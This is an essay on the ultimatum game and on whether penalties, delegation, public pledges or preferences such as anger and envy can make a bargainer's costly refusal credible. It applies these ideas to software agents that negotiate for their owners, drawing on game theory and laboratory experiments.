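# Can a willingness to refuse at a loss make a software agent's bargaining commitment credible?

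## The ultimatum game and why a costly refusal is hard to believe

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Economists began running experiments with the game in the late 1970s, and it has since become a standard tool for studying bargaining and fairness. It is also the simplest model of the problem facing a bargainer who threatens to walk away from a deal that is better than nothing. People, firms and governments all face this problem, and so do software agents that negotiate prices or divide resources for their owners. Such an agent could do well by turning down bad offers if the other side expects it to, but it is hard to give the other side a reason to expect this.

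### Ten dollars and two moves

In a 10-dollar ultimatum game, the proposer offers the responder a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10 and keeps the rest if the responder accepts. If the responder refuses, each player gets a disagreement payoff, the amount that player has without a deal. In the standard game, it is 0 for both. The two play once, as strangers, and both know the rules. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on the game in 1982. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) surveys the research that followed.

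Game theorists work out what two purely self-interested players would do by reasoning back from the last move, a method called backward induction. Suppose the proposer offers 1 dollar. Accepting brings the responder 1 dollar and refusing brings nothing, so the responder accepts. The same is true of any larger offer. At an offer of 0, the responder has no reason to choose either way. The responder's acceptance threshold, the smallest offer the responder will take, is therefore 1 dollar. A proposer who foresees this keeps 5 dollars by offering 5 and 9 dollars by offering 1, and so offers 1 dollar, or perhaps 0 in the hope that an indifferent responder accepts.

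The argument depends on the disagreement payoff. If somebody else had already promised the responder 3 dollars if the deal fell through, turning down 2 would earn the responder an extra dollar, and nobody would doubt the refusal. A refusal is hard to believe when it is costly, meaning that the offer is worth more to the refuser than no deal.

### An equilibrium that rests on an untested threat

Offers other than 1 dollar can also be stable outcomes. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their plan while the other's stays the same. Suppose the proposer plans to offer 5 dollars, and the responder plans to accept 5 or more and refuse anything less. If the proposer offered 4, the responder would refuse, and the proposer would get 0 instead of 5. If the proposer offered 6, they would keep only 4. The responder gets 5 by accepting the offer of 5 and 0 by refusing it. Planning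 to accept 4 as well wouldn't help the responder, because the proposer would still offer 5. The two plans are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

The same reasoning applies to thresholds other than 5. If the responder plans to refuse anything under 9, the proposer does best to offer 9 and keep 1. Güth and Kocher point out that every possible division of the sum is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium.

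The responder's plan to refuse 4 sustains the 5–5 split, and it costs the responder nothing because nobody offers 4. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, to deal with such cases. Each player's plan must be in that player's own interest at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. After an offer of 4, the only choice left is the responder's, between 4 dollars and nothing, and under the plan the responder takes nothing. The plan fails the requirement there, and it fails in the same way at 1, 2 and 3. The only responder plans that pass are those that accept every positive offer. Selten's later paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, describes the purpose of the original concept as excluding plans that prescribe disequilibrium behaviour in parts of the game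 that play never reaches.

A second argument leads to the same answer. For any given offer, a responder who accepts every positive amount earns at least as much as one who holds out for 5, and earns more if the proposer offers between 1 and 4, perhaps by mistake.

The difficulty lies in "taking the offer as given", because the point of toughness is to change the offer. Early game theory had trouble expressing this. John von Neumann had argued that theorists could reduce any game with several moves to a single stage in which all players choose complete plans at once. In that form, refusing 4 dollars is just part of a plan, and the analysis leaves out the moment when the responder faces the actual offer. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that this reduction tended to obscure the problem of credible threats. He credits the economist Thomas Schelling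 with leading Selten and others to return to games in which the order of moves matters.

### What the proposer has to believe

A threat is credible when the other side has good reason to believe that the threatener will carry it out. Suppose a proposer dividing 10 dollars can offer 5, which the responder will surely accept, or 1. Let q be the probability the proposer assigns to the responder refusing 1 dollar. The low offer is then worth 9 × (1 − q) to the proposer, and the fair offer is worth 5. The proposer makes the fair offer if q is greater than 4/9, or about 44 percent.

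The responder's actual resolve affects that calculation only by changing q, so being committed improves the offer only if the proposer believes it. A responder who would truly refuse, but whom the proposer expects to give in, is offered 1 dollar, refuses it and gets nothing. A responder who is bluffing, but whom the proposer believes, gets 5 dollars.

The proposer has a good reason to keep q low. Before the offer, the responder wants to seem tough because that might bring in 4 extra dollars. Once the proposer has offered 1 dollar, that gain is out of reach, and refusing just costs the responder a dollar. Myerson makes the general point that if a threat is valuable only for its influence on somebody's choice, there is no general reason to expect the threatener to want to carry it out after that choice has been made. A proposer who understands this can make the low offer and wait for the responder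 to accept. Repeated dealings ease the problem, since a refusal today may bring better offers later, but two strangers who play only once don't have that incentive to refuse.

### Refusing, punishing and extorting

People often confuse three acts that all involve accepting a loss to impose one on someone else: refusing a deal, paying to punish somebody, and threatening harm to extract a concession.

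A responder who refuses 2 dollars out of 10 gives up 2 dollars, and the proposer loses 8. Both end with nothing, as if they had never met. A costly refusal is one form of costly punishment, because the responder gives up money to reduce the proposer's payoff. Other forms don't involve refusing a deal. For example, the responder might accept the 2 dollars and then spend 1 of them to have 4 taken from the proposer.

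In a variant of the ultimatum game called the impunity game, the responder can refuse the offer, but the proposer keeps the larger share regardless. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, had the same people play both games. Proposers could offer either an even split or 80:20 in their own favour, and they did not know which game they were in, so unfair offers were about equally common in both. Responders refused 33.3 percent of the unfair offers when refusal cost the proposer money and only 6.5 percent when it did not. Most refusals in this experiment therefore seem to have depended on their effect on the proposer. Some earlier studies also found very few refusals in the impunity game, but others found about as many as in the ultimatum game.

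Extortion differs from both because it leaves the victim worse off than if he had never been approached, whether he gives in or the threat is carried out. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, gives a simple case. Alice and Bob have 10,000 dollars each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of 500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her 1,000. If Bob gives in, Alice has 11,000 and Bob has 9,000. If he resists and she presses the button, she has 9,500 and he has nothing.

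The Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* proposes this comparison with what would have happened anyway as a test for extortion. A threat is extortion if carrying it out leaves the victim worse off than the default, which walking away from a trade does not do. By this test, a responder who holds out for 5 dollars is not extorting the proposer, who can lose only the deal. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* calls this kind of threat, to wreck a deal unless the terms improve, "brinksmanship".

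The test depends on the default, and people can disagree about what the default is. A supplier who has made deliveries for twenty years and threatens to stop is declining a new trade if the default is no contract, but threatening harm if the default is continued deliveries. Tariff talks are a clearer case. If two countries are bargaining over cheese and automobiles and one threatens a purely punitive change to an unrelated tariff, the default is the tariff already in force, so the threat is extortionate.

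The distinction does not affect credibility, however. Once Bob has said no, pressing the button costs Alice 500 dollars and gains her nothing, just as refusing a low offer gains the responder nothing. Any device that makes a refusal believable could make Alice's threat believable too. It could also help Bob, because Alice would have no reason to make the threat if she knew for certain that he would never pay.

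### What people do

Human players do not behave as backward induction predicts. According to Güth and Kocher, proposers offer 40 to 50 percent of the sum on average, responders almost always accept such offers, and acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20 percent. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarises several meta-analyses: the mean offer is 41.5 percent, the mean acceptance threshold is 27.1 percent, and responders refuse about 16 percent of offers. The most common offer is an even split, and fewer than 4 percent of offers give the responder a tenth or less. People usually refuse offers of 20 percent or less, but groups differ a great deal. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* reports data from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues in which Kenyan farmers refused 90 percent of offers of one fifth, while students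 in the United States refused only 35 percent.

These refusals paid off for responders as a group. With 10 dollars at stake and the farmers' refusal rates, a proposer who offers 5 keeps 5, one who offers 4 keeps 5.76 on average, and one who offers 3 keeps 3.64 on average. Against the students, who refused less often, a proposer does best by offering 3, which leaves 5.95 on average. In both groups the most common offer was the one that paid the proposer best. CORE Econ adds that proposers may have disliked inequality themselves, and nobody knows whether they made the calculation. But if they did anticipate refusals, they relied on knowing what people in their own community were like, without any proof from the particular responder they faced. A proposer who meets an unfamiliar software agent has no such knowledge.

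### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956) described a way out of this problem in *An Essay on Bargaining*, well before the first ultimatum experiment. The essay considers situations in which a range of deals would be better for both sides than no deal, but more for one side means less for the other. Each side would rather concede than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so for any possible deal, at least one side would have accepted less. Schelling explained the outcome by tactics, above all deliberately and irreversibly giving up one's own freedom to choose. This tactic rests on the paradox that the "power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

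In the 10-dollar game, suppose the responder has become unable to accept less than 9 dollars, and the proposer learns this before making an offer. The responder still formally moves second, but the proposer now effectively makes the last decision, between keeping 1 dollar and keeping none. The responder gets 9 dollars because it has fewer options. A commitment is this kind of restriction on one's later choices, made before the other side chooses.

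It also follows that shrewdness can be a handicap. Schelling remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate person. In his example, a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him 10 dollars is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

To separate the logic of commitment from the practical difficulty of achieving it, Schelling imagines a culture in which everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to attach them to an offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. He then makes the parties bargain by letter. The oath binds the writer on signing, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Until then, the writer has given up all flexibility without gaining anything, and the other party may be signing an incompatible oath. In another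 version, only some people treat the oath as binding. They have the advantage over everyone else, so long as everyone knows who they are.

Outside such a culture, a bargainer needs another way to make its refusal credible. This might be a penalty for giving in, a delegate with fixed instructions or, for a software agent, a program that the other side can read. In each case, we need to know what makes the agent refuse once a low offer has arrived and refusing only loses money, and how the other side knows, before making its offer, that the agent will refuse.

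## Making refusal the better choice with penalties, delegates and removed options

A purely self-interested responder will still refuse 4 dollars out of 10 if accepting costs it more than 4 dollars, or if someone has removed its ability to accept. The responder's preferences stay the same, but the penalty changes the game's payoffs and the removed option changes the available moves. Backward induction then works in the responder's favour, because a proposer who knows about the arrangement and reasons back from the last move will expect a refusal.

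### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that, before the offer arrives, the responder signs a contract to pay a third party k dollars if it accepts anything below a threshold m. Accepting an offer x below m then brings x − k, and refusing brings 0, so the responder refuses if k is greater than x. For it to refuse every offer below m, including those just short of m, k must be at least m. A responder with a disagreement payoff of d gives up less by refusing, so it needs a penalty of only m − d.

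With a threshold of 5 dollars, the responder would end up with these amounts:

| Offer | Refuse | Accept, penalty of 2 | Accept, penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With a penalty of 5 dollars, accepting any offer from 1 to 4 dollars is worse for the responder than refusing, so the proposer offers 5 and the responder never pays the penalty. If the penalty is only 2 dollars, the responder still gains 1 dollar by accepting 3, so the proposer offers 3 and keeps 7. The third party collects 2 dollars, and the responder is left with 1, the same as it would have got without the contract.

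A threshold can also be too high for the penalty behind it. Suppose the penalty is 5 dollars. A responder who sets the threshold at 5 dollars gets 5. One who sets it at 9 would still accept 6, since that leaves 1 dollar after the penalty. A proposer who works this out offers 6, so the responder ends up with 1 dollar instead of 5.

Some penalties grow with the size of the concession, as loss of face often does, so they are weakest against offers just below the demand. If a responder demands 5 and loses a dollar for every dollar it concedes, accepting 4 leaves it with 3, and accepting 3 leaves it with 1. Only offers of 2 or less are worth refusing, so the proposer again offers 3.

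### Bets, boards and public pledges

Schelling illustrated the tactic with a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars and wants to convince the seller that he won't pay more than 16,000. A true claim is easier to prove than a false one, so the buyer should make his claim true. If he values the house for the short walk to his shop, he could move the shop so that the house is worth only 16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing by buying at that price. Instead, he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000. At any higher price, he would gain less than 4,000 from the purchase and lose 5,000 on the bet. A forfeit of 3,000 would be too small, because the seller could ask for 16,900 and the buyer would still come out 100 dollars ahead.

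Schelling also saw that a seller might undo the bet by paying the third party to release the buyer. The third party can waive the penalty because it is owed to him, and he collects nothing if the house sells for 16,000. The seller can therefore offer him a modest sum and threaten to sell at 16,000 if he declines. The seller would then be negotiating with the third party instead of the buyer, and might or might not find him easier to reach. Betting with many people would make this harder, since the seller would have to deal with all of them. If the deposit were destroyed instead of paid to someone, the seller would have nobody to bribe. A software agent might arrange this with a smart contract, a program that holds money and releases it by fixed rules.

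Removing the option to concede avoids having to decide how large the penalty should be. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most 16,000 dollars for a house. If the board can't meet again for several months, the agent can't pay 17,000. A messenger can serve the same purpose if the sender is too far away to send new instructions before time runs out. Both arrangements work because the people who would want to concede can't be reached.

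Public pledges work through reputation. Schelling describes union officials who persuade their members that management could pay $2, and even that a negotiator who gets much less must be incompetent. When management offers $1.60, the officials cannot accept without risking their own positions. This works only if the members learn both the original demand and the final settlement, so an employer can prevent it by insisting on secret talks.

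Public pledges can also fail. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives the example of Greece's negotiations with its creditors in 2015. On 15 May the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, assured Greeks that his government would not back down on pensions and labour. On 13 July he accepted terms that violated almost all of his "red lines" in return for a rescue package of 86 billion euros. Most observers had doubted that Greece would hold to those red lines. Tatur calls this kind of commitment device low-quality because it usually leaves the bargainer free to retreat without penalty. For example, a politician may find a good excuse, or a court may decline to enforce a contract.

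Even so, weak commitment devices can matter. In Tatur's model, each side sees that the other has tried to commit but not whether the attempt worked. A party's share grows as its chance of success rises relative to the other's, even when that chance is very small.

### The cost of backing down

In two economic models, bargaining power comes from the penalty for backing down. Dutta (2012) compares them in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, and they differ in who knows the size of that penalty. In the first, which Vincent Crawford published in 1982, two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the total available, each bargainer chooses whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other's demand leaves. The penalty for backing down is the same however much a bargainer concedes, but neither side knows its penalty when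 it makes its demand, and each later learns only its own. Both may then find the penalty too high to back down, and the deal fails.

Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, assumes instead that both sides know the penalties for backing down from the start and that a larger concession brings a larger penalty. The outcome then follows the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains between two parties, with the penalties taken into account. The two sides always reach a deal, and a bargainer's share is larger when its added penalty for conceding a little more is higher.

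Dutta keeps Muthoo's known costs but has the bargainers choose between sticking and accepting, as Crawford did. In the simplest version, each side loses a fixed amount for every dollar it concedes. If that amount is 1 dollar for both, either side's equilibrium share can lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. If it rises to 3 dollars for one side only, that side gets between 60 and 80 percent. It still can't get everything, because if it demanded almost everything, backing down would leave the opponent worse off than having no deal, so the opponent would stick.

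A penalty that rises with the concession helps more in Dutta's model than it helped the responder in the 10-dollar game. The proposer in that game could reduce the offer until it was barely worth accepting, whereas neither side in Dutta's model can make such a final offer. A software agent's penalty therefore has to suit the bargaining procedure, and against a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the safe choice is a fixed penalty at least as large as the threshold.

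### Visible and hidden thresholds

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) shows experimentally how much it matters whether the proposer can see a commitment. In Jena, Germany, 288 students bargained over 12 euros, in whole euros, for 16 rounds. Each student kept the same role and met a new opponent every round. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing, so a deal was worth 10 euros more to the pair than no deal.

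A third of the students played with hidden thresholds. The responder entered the smallest acceptable offer, the proposer made an offer without seeing that number, and they had a deal if the offer was high enough. Another third played with visible thresholds. The proposer saw the number before making an offer, and the responder could raise it afterwards but not lower it. In both games, a responder who had entered 6 could not accept 5, but the proposer knew the threshold only in the second. The remaining students played a two-sided game in which the proposer could also commit to a minimum share. Both players made their commitments at the same time and saw each other's before the proposer made an offer.

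If thresholds are hidden, self-interested players reasoning backwards would leave all 12 euros to the proposer. If they are visible, the responder should commit to 10 euros, since the proposer can't get more than 2 by letting the deal fail. Chlaß and Miettinen also predicted 10 euros for the responder in the two-sided game, where the proposer gains nothing by committing because they can always wait, see what the responder has demanded and offer exactly that.

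No responder committed to 10. The average commitment was about 6.4 euros, and the most common was 6, an equal split of the total. The statistical method treats a choice of 6 as anywhere between 6 and 6.99, so the average of the whole numbers people chose was probably closer to 6. In the two-sided game, proposers committed too, although they had no reason to, and by the end almost everyone in both roles demanded 5 or 6.

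Responders used their power cautiously but still gained from it. By the last round, visible thresholds were 2.7 euros higher than hidden ones when only the responder could commit, and 2.4 euros higher when both sides could. Responders also earned 2.3 and 2.4 euros more, respectively. Hidden thresholds fell over the rounds, which makes sense because a threshold the proposer can't see can't raise the offer and can only block a deal.

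The responders' extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed. Proposers' last-round earnings did not differ significantly between the hidden-threshold game and either of the others. Compared with the hidden-threshold game, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when thresholds were visible and 26 points more likely in the two-sided game. In the late rounds, almost every pair reached a deal in both commitment games, while refusals kept destroying money in the hidden-threshold game. A proposer who has to guess a threshold sometimes guesses too low, but if the threshold is visible, the proposer knows which offers will fail, so a firm responder doesn't have to prove its firmness by refusing.

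Schmitt, Shupp and colleagues (2008), in *Pre-commitment and personality*, also found that offers rose when responders stated a binding minimum.

### Why responders stopped at half

When a responder commits to 9 euros, the proposer faces an ultimatum and can either agree and get 3 euros or refuse and get 2. People in that position often refuse, so a responder may have had good reason to ask for less than the theoretical maximum. Proposers in the visible-threshold game only partly learned to give in.

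Chlaß and Miettinen doubt that a dislike of unequal payoffs explains the pattern by itself. A responder with a visible threshold has almost the same incentives as a proposer in the ordinary ultimatum game, yet responders stayed much closer to an equal split. Random error doesn't explain it either. In a model where people make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more, responders in the two-sided game should commit to more than proposers, but the two sides' commitments were indistinguishable in the final round.

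Chlaß and Miettinen favour two other explanations. One is reciprocity. Proposers respond with goodwill to a modest commitment, which leaves them good options, and with spite to a commitment above half, which rules out an equal split. The other is a concern for equal freedom of choice. In the ordinary game, the proposer can choose among many offers, while the responder can only accept or reject. A moderate commitment narrows that gap, and an extreme one reverses it. The students took a test of moral reasoning after the bargaining, and those who reasoned in terms of equal rights tended to behave as the second explanation predicts. This is only a correlation, because the experiment did not vary people's motives directly.

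The equal split may also have helped because everybody recognises it. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016) call bargaining power "soft leverage" when it rests on such a focal point, an outcome both sides can expect without discussing it. They contrast it with the hard leverage of binding commitments. A responder who makes a binding commitment to an equal split has both kinds of leverage.

The nearly perfect agreement rate depended on favourable conditions. The computer enforced every commitment, and both players knew the total and what each would get without a deal. A bargainer without that knowledge can commit to demanding more than the other side is able to give. *To Commit or not to Commit?* (2014) describes Konrad and Thum's model of negotiations over a public good, in which each party's costs are private and one-sided commitment makes agreement less likely.

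### When people choose the penalty themselves

Outside a laboratory, responders aren't given a perfect way to commit. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders chose both a threshold and the penalty for accepting less, and proposers saw both numbers. Responders could therefore set m and k from the calculation above. Fewer than 40 percent chose a penalty high enough to make the threshold fully credible, although proposers were more likely to give in and offer more to those who did.

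These partial commitments are puzzling, because a sufficient penalty would have cost nothing as long as the proposer met the threshold. Chen and colleagues tested whether responders wanted to leave room for a deal in case the proposer's own minimum was high. They told some responders what that minimum was, and the results suggested that this was not the motive. Women and people averse to inequality were more likely to choose a penalty that was too small, but that does not establish why. The designer of a software agent can at least avoid the error by checking that the penalty is large enough to enforce the threshold before the agent announces either.

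Not using an available means of commitment can count against a bargainer. In *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025) studied settlement offers in a simulated dispute over a defective phone, in which 2,041 people in the United Kingdom faced programmed opponents. Only the defendant knew how much the defect was worth. In some versions, a defendant could promise to pay a research fund the value of the defect if the plaintiff refused the offer and the case went to trial. The promise was cheaper for defendants with strong cases, and they made it more often.

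Plaintiffs were more likely to accept offers that came with the promise. When defendants could have made the promise and didn't, plaintiffs turned down some generous offers, apparently taking the omission as a sign that the defendant's case was weak. The penalty here backed a claim about the facts, not a threat to refuse. Still, an agent known to be able to bind itself may look weak if it bargains without doing so.

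### Sending a delegate

The closest human precedent for sending a software agent is sending another person. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, added delegates to an ultimatum game. As Chlaß and Miettinen summarise the experiment, either side benefited from using a delegate when the other side could see the delegate's incentives. But when the proposer could not observe a responder's delegation, the responder's share fell. Proposers thought the delegate more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer, and the responder could not correct that belief with an instruction the proposer never saw.

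Proposers also gained from using delegates, although they were not using them to commit to anything. *Delegated Trust* (Fershtman, 2007) suggests two reasons. Responders may accept an unfair offer more easily when it comes from a third party, or they may hesitate to punish the proposer because refusing would also hurt the delegate. The second reason applies less to a software agent, which ordinarily has no fee to lose, but the first might carry over. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, participants were surprisingly willing to accept offers from a programmed opponent that left them with no gain, which people rarely do in ultimatum games with other people. But that comparison is with earlier studies, and the researchers had told participants that the program always made rational choices.

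Instructing a responder to "refuse anything below 5 dollars" is similar to the board's order to its buyer. The commitment is weaker if the owner can change the instruction during the negotiation, because after a low offer the owner will want the agent to accept. The owner has to give up the power to intervene, and the proposer has to know that the owner has done so.

Claiming to have delegated does not establish this. *Lying about Delegation* examines an ultimatum game in which a proposer can hand the decision to a third party, but the responder cannot check whether the proposer has done so. The proposer can therefore decide personally and blame the third party. The owner of a software agent could similarly announce that the agent's minimum is fixed while keeping the ability to lower it.

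## Agents that prefer to refuse, and agents that imitate them

A responder with no contract, delegate or audience will still refuse 1 dollar out of 10 if it would rather have nothing. Anger may have this effect in people, because someone furious about a low offer gets satisfaction from refusing it, and that satisfaction may be worth more to them than a dollar. A proposer who knows this only has to work out whether the responder is the angry kind. This gives other responders a reason to act as if they were angry.

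### Frank's argument about anger

The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) and in the book *Passions within Reason* (1988). In the paper, Frank considers which tastes would serve people well when they need to commit to something they will later find unattractive. His example is blushing, which can give away a lie and embarrass the liar. But being known as a blusher can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other.

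The argument has three steps when applied to the ultimatum game. Anger makes a person refuse a low offer whatever the refusal costs. Other people can tell in advance who would get angry. A self-interested proposer therefore offers that person more. If all three steps hold, a hot-tempered responder can end up richer than a calm one, even though every refusal loses money.

An emotion can serve the same purpose as the penalties in Schelling's examples without a third party to enforce it. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* illustrates this with another of Schelling's problems, in which a kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that she will report him. She promises to keep quiet, but she would face no penalty for breaking her promise. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could expose the other, but few victims have such a crime to confess. Frank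 answers that emotions often provide the missing commitment. If the kidnapper could see that she would feel too guilty to break her word, he could let her go.

Anger also has an advantage over Schelling's bet, because the proposer can't pay a third party to cancel it. But people can't simply choose how angry they will be, and the proposer has no document to inspect.

### Preferring nothing to a bad deal

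Economists can describe such a responder without treating refusal as a mistake. In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of people who care about their own money but also dislike unequal outcomes. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) explains that in this model, a player loses some utility for every dollar they are behind the other player, and a possibly different amount for every dollar they are ahead. The weight on being behind, written *a*, represents envy.

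Let the sum be 1 and the offer be x, with x below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − x, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2x. Accepting is worth

x − a(1 − 2x),

and refusing is worth 0, since both players then have nothing. The responder refuses when the first amount is negative, which happens when x is less than

a / (1 + 2a).

With 10 dollars to divide, the acceptance thresholds are:

| Envy weight a | Threshold in dollars |
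|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 4.76 |

The mean threshold of 27.1 percent that Schank and Miller reported corresponds to an envy weight of about 0.6. The threshold never exceeds one half at any weight, because an even split gives the responder nothing to envy. Envy therefore cannot make a responder refuse an even split of 5 dollars, whereas a contract with a 9-dollar penalty could make it refuse anything below 9 dollars.

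These refusals meet Selten's requirement of subgame perfection. After an offer of 2 dollars, a responder with an envy weight of 1 compares nothing with 2 − 6 = −4, and refuses because refusing is better. The refusal costs money but not utility. (Whether it is rational to have such a preference, or to act on it once it has failed to deter a low offer, is a separate dispute among philosophers.)

The model can explain much of what people do, including why Buskens and colleagues saw so few refusals in the impunity game, where turning down an unfair offer only widens the gap between the two players' payoffs.

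But envy alone doesn't explain how refusals depend on the proposer's choice. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2022), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game: Why do people reject unfair offers?*, point to two experiments. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people refuse less often when a computer generates the offer. Armin Falk and colleagues found in 2003 that an unequal offer meets fewer refusals if the proposer's only alternative was worse for the responder. If people gave envy a fixed weight, neither change should matter, because the payoffs are the same. Both results make sense if anger serves to influence proposers, since punishing someone who had no better offer to make achieves little.

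In Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's model, players care about what would happen if everyone behaved as they do. A player who would refuse their own offer does badly by this test, because two such players would never reach a deal. This moral concern never produces a refusal by itself. A player turns down positive offers only if they have some spite, meaning that they put a negative weight on the other player's money when they are behind. If that spite is small, a stronger moral concern raises the lowest offer they will accept.

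They also used behaviour from an earlier experiment to predict who would refuse. Two types of people had positive thresholds, below which they would refuse an offer. One type gives away nothing when free to divide a sum as they like, and the other gives away a substantial share. A proposer therefore cannot rely on generosity as a sign that someone will accept a poor offer.

The designer of a software agent could write the envy formula into the agent's objective. A language model might instead have acquired a similar preference from human writing. Researchers can test for this by making the model unfair offers. In either case, the preference improves the offers the agent receives only if proposers can learn of it.

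### Reading a temper in advance

*Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people can spot someone who refuses low offers. Responders were photographed before they were told what game they would play, and filmed by webcam during it. Separate observers then looked at pairs of photographs, each pair showing one responder who had refused a low offer and one who had accepted one, and had to pick the refuser. In the published version, observers did 10 percent better than random guessing, or about 55 right answers in 100 pairs if the improvement is relative to the 50 expected from guessing. Responders who felt angry at a low offer were more likely to refuse it.

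A signal this weak can leave a hot-tempered responder worse off than a calm one. Suppose proposers offer 5 dollars to anyone who looks like a refuser and 1 dollar to everyone else, and they read each face correctly 55 percent of the time. A hot-tempered responder gets 5 dollars in 55 percent of games and refuses 1 dollar in the rest, for an average of 2.75 dollars. A calm responder gets 5 dollars in the 45 percent of games where he passes for hot-tempered and accepts 1 dollar in the rest, for an average of 2.80 dollars. The hot-tempered responder earns more only if proposers are right more than five times in nine, or about 55.6 percent of the time.

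Under these assumptions, the measured accuracy is therefore very close to the level at which anger would become advantageous. Photographs of strangers also provide little evidence, and people who know each other or argue face to face have much more.

The signal also has to be able to change what proposers offer. The fair offer becomes worthwhile when a proposer's estimate reaches 44 percent. A reading that is right 55 percent of the time shifts the estimate so little that it crosses that threshold only if it started between about 40 and 49 percent.

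Angry expressions seem to influence proposers. In one experiment, proposers read a threat while watching a film clip of either an angry or a neutral face. When the responder demanded 70 percent, proposers offered more if the face was angry. The expression made no difference when the responder demanded an even split, which was believable anyway. But if looking angry can raise offers, a calm person has a good reason to look angry, so Frank's argument also requires that anger be hard to fake. A software agent has no involuntary expressions, and any agent can easily produce an angry message.

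### Why a population might keep its refusers

Past behaviour is another source of information. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, studied what happens when proposers can learn which deals a responder has accepted from others. In their evolutionary model, each player has a fixed offer and a fixed acceptance threshold, and doesn't reason about the game. Strategies that earn more become more common through inheritance or imitation.

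They begin with a version that allows only two possible offers. Suppose these are 4 dollars and 1 dollar out of 10, and everyone in the population offers 4 and refuses 1. A newcomer who also offers 4 but would accept 1 earns as much as everyone else, because nobody offers 1. Players like this can therefore become common by chance. Once they make up more than two thirds of the population, a proposer who offers 1 earns more on average than the 6 dollars that a fair proposer keeps. Low offers then spread, the remaining refusers lose money, and the population ends up with everyone offering and accepting 1 dollar.

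Information about past deals prevents this drift. If proposers sometimes discover that a responder accepts low offers and then offer that responder less, soft players earn less than tough ones, even while everyone normally offers 4. This holds even though the average reduction can be very small. A population in which everyone makes and accepts low offers is still stable, but so is one in which everyone makes and demands fair offers. In the long run, random disturbances favour the fair population.

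Nowak and colleagues then simulated 100 players who could make any offer and have any threshold. In each generation, a player played about 50 games as proposer and 50 as responder, and left offspring in proportion to its winnings. The offspring inherited its strategy with small random changes. A fraction of the population heard about each accepted deal. Proposers usually offered either their standard amount or the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted, whichever was less. Occasionally they tried a slightly lower offer.

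When nobody heard about past deals, offers and thresholds fell almost to zero. As more players heard about them, both rose towards one half, with thresholds slightly lower than offers. Refusing was still a loss, but it protected the responder's reputation with other proposers. Responders were not refusing to get better treatment from the same proposer later, since no pair had to meet twice.

The researchers partly built the even split into the model. They excluded any player whose offer and threshold totaled more than the whole sum, on the grounds that people shouldn't demand more as responders than they would keep as proposers. They note that without this restriction, perfect information would reverse the game. The responder's threshold would effectively be the offer, and proposers would give away almost everything.

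Akdeniz and van Veelen rebuilt the model without that restriction. Their proposers see a responder's threshold with a fixed probability, and their reaction to it can also evolve. When proposers can never see thresholds, refusing only lowers a responder's payoff. As the probability of seeing them rises, thresholds rise, and so do the offers proposers make when they can't see the threshold. A tough responder can therefore benefit from the general reputation of responders even when the proposer knows nothing about that particular responder.

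Akdeniz and van Veelen also tested the idea that refusals are just errors. Turning down a tiny offer costs little, so a population under weak pressure to maximise earnings might never stop doing it. In models based on this idea, a threshold of zero should be the most common, and higher thresholds should be progressively rarer. They pooled the results of several experiments in which people had stated their thresholds, and found more between a quarter and a half of the sum than below a quarter. They conclude that a successful evolutionary explanation must include some benefit to refusers. Being known as a refuser would be such a benefit, but the distribution of thresholds doesn't prove that it was the one that mattered.

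Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied the more general question in *Evolution of Preferences*. In their model, players act on their preferences, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Any stable outcome must be efficient if players can observe each other's preferences, and a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs if they can't. For outcomes in which players don't randomise, these results mostly hold when observation is almost perfect or almost absent, but even a slight chance of observation can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium that would be stable without it.

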